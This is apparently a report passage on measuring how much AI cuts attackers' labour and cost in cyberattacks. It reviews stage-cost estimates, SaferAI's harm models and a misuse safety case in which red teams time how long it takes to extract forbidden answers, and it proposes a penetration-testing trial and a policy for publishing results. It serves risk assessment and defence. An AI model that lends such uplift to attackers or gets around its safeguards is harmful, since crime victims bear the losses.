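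For the second step, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. They assumed that a Google specialist of median skill did the work without AI. The team valued each day of work based on a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of an attack's resources.

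| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Builds or adapts the malicious software | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does damage | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | Gets the malicious software to the target | 4 | 8% |
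| Command and control | Directs hijacked machines remotely | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3% |

An assessor can use these shares to estimate how much an attacker would save if AI sped up one stage. Halving the cost of weaponization would cut the cost of the average attack by 18 percent, while making installation free would cut it by only 3 percent. The shares are more useful than the dollar amounts because few gangs pay Google salaries. A gang that paid a tenth as much would spend far less on every stage, but the shares would be roughly the same.

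The experts considered only attacks that did, or could have done, exceptional damage, so the shares may be quite different for routine crime such as phishing. At first, only one or two people made estimates for each attack.

For the third step, the team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges, allowing up to 30 commands for each. The model solved both of the simplest challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was highest for avoiding detection (40 percent) and developing malware (30 percent), and lower for gathering information (11 percent) and exploiting vulnerabilities (6 percent).

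The team also shaded a chart of attack stages by how much AI might reduce their cost, but gave no amounts. The results are also out of date because the model is several generations old. Even so, the framework comes closer than the other two methods to measuring replaced labor, because its baseline is the number of days a skilled person needs. To complete it, someone would have to time professionals and a current model on the same stages.

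### Estimating the number of attacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI and its partners estimated the harm from a year of attacks across nine scenarios. The attackers range from amateurs with up to $1,000 to the top cyber units of leading states.

After setting a baseline from incident data, the team split each attack into steps and estimated the chance of completing each step given success in the one before. They multiplied these chances to get the attack's success rate. Estimators then judged how the chances, the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Finally, a computer drew random combinations of values from the estimators' ranges to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

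The paper reports three kinds of uplift separately. Efficacy uplift is the success rate with AI divided by the baseline success rate. Target uplift is an increase in attackers' ability to go after larger, better-defended victims, and has no formula. The third is:

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, at the baseline)

To measure replaced labor, an assessor should count attackers separately from attempts, because some new attackers may have gained an ability they previously lacked.

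| What the team estimated | Result with the best AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Total expected harm | Higher in seven of nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs |
| Efficacy | Higher in seven of nine scenarios |
| Volume | Higher in general, most of all in phishing by amateurs and data theft by groups of one to three people; lower in top-level espionage |
| Target | No clear increase for ransomware; some sign of more attackers going after large infrastructure |

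The two scenarios in which total harm fell were top-level espionage and ransomware against large companies. The team attributes this partly to estimators who thought that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, and partly to how they stated their uncertainty. For quantities such as attempts, the model calculates the average from a low value *a*, a best guess *m* and a high value *b*:

average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

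Suppose the baseline has a low estimate of 5 attacks a year, a best guess of 10 and a high estimate of 105, for a weighted average of 25. If an estimator keeps the same best guess for attackers with AI but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average drops to 10. AI then appears to prevent more than half of the attacks, although the estimator never suggested that. The apparent fall in espionage is therefore weak evidence that AI makes espionage rarer.

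Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The team approached 43 people, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates while playing five kinds of security professional. In the scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts also disagreed with each other far more about quantities than about probabilities. The method is therefore weakest at estimating volume, which is the product of two quantities and matters most for replaced labor.

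The experts disagreed about how much AI would increase attempts per attacker. Some argued that finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits takes up most of a gang's time, and that AI could drastically reduce that time. Others doubted that a gang would want to launch so many more attacks, since they might attract attention. Attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor to the change in harm in any scenario, but it could still be a large one, because attempts could double in a scenario where the number of attackers tripled.

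Another weakness is that neither benchmark tests social engineering, so the estimate for phishing, where the model shows the largest uplift, rests on performance on technical hacking tasks. Models also have little room left to improve on Cybench. SaferAI's estimates assumed a model that solved 55 percent of Cybench tasks. By July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) had measured GPT-5.5 at 94 percent. Hours of work per attack would remain informative for longer, because they can keep falling after a model solves every challenge.

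### Time as the price of an attack

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start from the time an attacker has to invest. They describe how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from novices below a chosen limit. Their novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt means more than two weeks of work toward a large-scale harm. They calculate annual risk as:

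*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected attempts per year | Expert judgment |
| *D* | Expected damage per success | Expert judgment |
| *p*(*t*) | Chance of success after investing time *t* | Expert judgment, plus tests of the model's abilities |
| *f*(*t*) | How the time that attackers will invest varies from person to person | Expert judgment |

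The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The developer calculates *R* without the model, with an unrestricted model and with a safeguarded one. For the safeguarded model, a red team records how long it takes to get forbidden answers, and the developer adds that time to the length of the attack. If an attack takes 30 days of work with the model, and the answers it requires take another 15 days to extract, the attacker needs 45 days to reach the same chance of success.

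The formula converts saved time into a higher chance of success. Suppose a novice will spend three months on an attack, with a 2 percent chance of success, and would have a 10 percent chance after six months. A model that doubles the novice's speed raises the chance to 10 percent. Risk rises fivefold, but the number of attempts stays the same because Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number per year. That simplification is reasonable for someone who wants to cause one disaster, but it fits a thief poorly because a thief can start again the next day.

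The model needs an extension to cover repeated crime. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people who can carry out an attack, each person has a limit on how much time they would spend on attacks in a year. Fifty people would spend 100 hours, 100 people would spend 50 hours, 250 people would spend 20 hours, and 600 people would spend 5 hours. Each person makes as many attempts as fit into that time.

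| Hours per attempt | Attempts by the 50 most committed people | Attempts by everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

A tenfold fall in the time per attempt leads to a thirtyfold rise in attempts. Existing attackers make ten times as many attempts, and another 350 people join because the attack now takes less time than they are willing to spend on it. If everyone stopped after one attempt, the number of attempts would rise only from 50 to 400.

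The result depends on how many people are close to the point where the attack becomes worth their time, and nobody has good data on that for criminals. Clymer and co-authors call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is much easier to find out how many hours an attack takes.

### A trial that counts hours

Researchers could measure replaced labor directly by choosing a known attack that skilled people already complete, holding the success rate constant and recording how much work each success takes. For an intrusion into a practice network, for example, they could randomly assign professional penetration testers to three groups. The first would have no AI, the second would have the models that attackers can already use, and the third would also have the new model. The first group would provide a pre-AI baseline and the second a post-AI baseline. All the testers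 would practice beforehand so that the recorded hours mostly reflect routine work rather than learning.

To hold success constant, the researchers would need a pilot to find out how much checking and correction the AI-assisted groups must do to succeed as often as the group without AI. They would then require that amount in the main trial. If success rates still differed, they would report each group's rate.

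In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge, 42 cents, but it refused 91 percent of attempts and solved the challenge in only 9 percent. Someone who compared models only by cost per success would choose one that rarely did the task.

The success rate an attacker needs also depends on how many targets are available. The same team found that DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76 percent of challenges with a spending limit of $0.80 per challenge and 86 percent with a limit of $2.10. The average cost per solve rose from $1.03 to $1.45, and each additional solve cost about $4.60. An attacker with many similar targets would do better with the lower limit, while one who needed to break into a particular company might pay for the higher one. Researchers could therefore run the trial at two success rates.

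They would record three results:

- **Human hours per success.** This includes setup, supervision, checking and failed attempts, but not time when a model runs unattended.
- **Total cost per success.** This adds model fees and other expenses to the hours, priced at a stated wage.
- **Attempts per operator.** Researchers give each operator more targets at once until the success rate falls below the fixed level.

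The third result needs its own test because an operator who spends one hour on each attempt may not manage 40 attempts in a 40-hour week, for instance if several agents get stuck at the same time.

The numbers in this table are invented. They assume a wage of $60 an hour.

| Invented results | No AI | Existing models | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, held constant | 50% | 50% | 50% |
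| Human hours per attempt | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Model fees per attempt | $0 | $40 | $170 |
| Other costs per attempt | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Total cost per attempt | $1,300 | $620 | $330 |
| **Human hours per success** | 40 | 16 | 2 |
| **Total cost per success** | $2,600 | $1,240 | $660 |
| **Attempts per operator in a 40-hour week** | 2 | 5 | 30 |

Compared with no AI, the new model cuts human hours by 95 percent and cost by 75 percent. A gang could make 15 times as many attempts with the same number of skilled operators, but only about four times as many with the same budget. An assessor needs both figures because some gangs run out of people first and others run out of money first.

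Researchers should use total hours to calculate how much labor AI saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, defines the saving as the share of all unaided working time that people no longer spend. Averaging the percentage saved on each task instead can be very misleading. If one task falls from an hour to six minutes and another still takes 19 hours, the average saving per task is 45 percent, but total hours fall by only 4.5 percent.

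The same problem affects tests of a single step. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that models drew up attack graphs, which map possible routes through a system, 62 to 450 times more cheaply than a human expert at $45 an hour. The expert's work cost at most $67.50 per exercise, so the saving matters little to an attack that takes weeks. If researchers recorded the hours spent on each stage of an attack, they could tell which savings substantially reduce the total.

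*Counting the Bandages* also gives a way to account for mistakes that a success rate misses. It divides the time saved per task by the increase in the rate of mistakes. In the invented trial, the new model saves 19 hours per attempt compared with no AI. If it also made operators 5 percentage points more likely to leave evidence that exposes the gang, the saving would be worthwhile only if the gang lost less than 380 hours of work (19 ÷ 0.05) each time it was exposed.

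The trial could be fairly small. If about two-thirds of operators finish within a factor of two of the typical time, researchers would need about 16 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of hours at the usual significance threshold. They would need about 430 per group to have the same chance of detecting a doubling of novices' success rate from 5 to 10 percent. Professionals cost more to recruit, but probably not enough to make the smaller trial more expensive.

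### Wages, prices and hidden costs

The researchers would know their participants' wages but not what criminals earn, and the wage can determine whether using the model saves money. At $5 an hour, an attempt in the invented trial would cost $200 without AI and $275 with the new model. The model would still save 19 hours, but the gang would have no financial reason to use it. The new model is cheaper than unaided work only at wages above about $9 an hour. Researchers should therefore publish the hours and price them at several wages.

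Model fees change too. If the new model's fee fell from $170 to $17, a gang that pays $5 an hour would spend $122 per attempt, well below the $200 for unaided work. The researchers could recalculate the costs every few months without rerunning the trial, as long as they had recorded how much text the models processed.

Other expenses are harder to find out. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that attackers reveal little about their staff and costs, and that what they do reveal mostly concerns successful attacks. Seized records and interviews with insiders can fill some gaps, but an assessor would still have to try a range of values.

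A fixed basket of attacks can also understate how far costs have fallen. Suppose a gang carries out two kinds of attack equally often, each costing $100, and AI cuts the cost of one to $10. The basket becomes 45 percent cheaper, but a gang that switches entirely to the cheaper attack saves 90 percent. Assessors would need to update the basket as criminals change their methods, and keep pricing the old one so that results stay comparable.

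### How attackers and defenders respond

A trial can measure how many attempts an operator is able to make, but not how many a gang will choose to make. An assessor could report the whole range, which in the invented example runs from no increase to a fifteenfold increase, and narrow it later with counts of real incidents. The attack may also change. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, used to lock victims' files as well as steal their data, but now increasingly just steals data. If locking files took much of the time, hours measured on the old attack would overstate the group's current work.

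Defenders will use AI as well. SaferAI's risk models leave out their response, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. Researchers running a labor trial could test how much this response matters by repeating the trial on networks whose defenders have AI. For example, those defenders might cut a 50 percent success rate to 20 percent for people without AI and to 10 percent for people with the new model, because its agents are easier to detect.

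| Invented cost per success | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | $2,600 | $6,500 |
| Attackers with the new model | $660 | $3,300 |

The new model still saves attackers money against either kind of defender. But when both sides use AI, a successful attack costs more than it did when neither side had it. Testing only the attackers' side would therefore overstate the risk, while testing only against the best defenders would leave out organizations that cannot afford such strong defenses.

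Some evidence suggests that AI can save defenders labor. Kassianik and colleagues had models investigate simulated break-ins using security records, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 94 percent of the points at a total cost of about $29. However, the exercise is old and public, and some models could answer many of its questions without looking at the records, so they may have seen the answers in training. The test also covered investigating a break-in afterward, not stopping one in progress.

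### Who decides how much is too much

Even a perfect measurement of labor would not determine how many additional attacks are acceptable. Clymer and his co-authors leave the risk limit to the developer's safety framework, but the SaferAI team hopes estimates of expected harm will help regulators set one. Developers know their models best, but they profit from a release, and other people bear most of the losses from crime. That is a good reason to give the decision to a public body, even though governments may be slow and will depend on developers for much of the data.

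The limit should not be a simple count of attempts, because a thousand more phishing emails do far less damage than a thousand more intrusions. A regulator could limit expected losses instead, but it would then have to estimate how attackers will behave, and uncertainty about their behavior already makes volume so hard to predict.

A requirement to publish would be easier to apply. For example, developers could be required to report any model that at least halves the human hours needed for each successful attack of a listed type, compared with a fixed, dated baseline. They would not have to predict how criminals will respond, and would not automatically have to withhold the model. A public body could combine reports from several developers with crime statistics, which no single company can do, and decide whether the extra attacks call for limits on access, more spending on defense, or neither.
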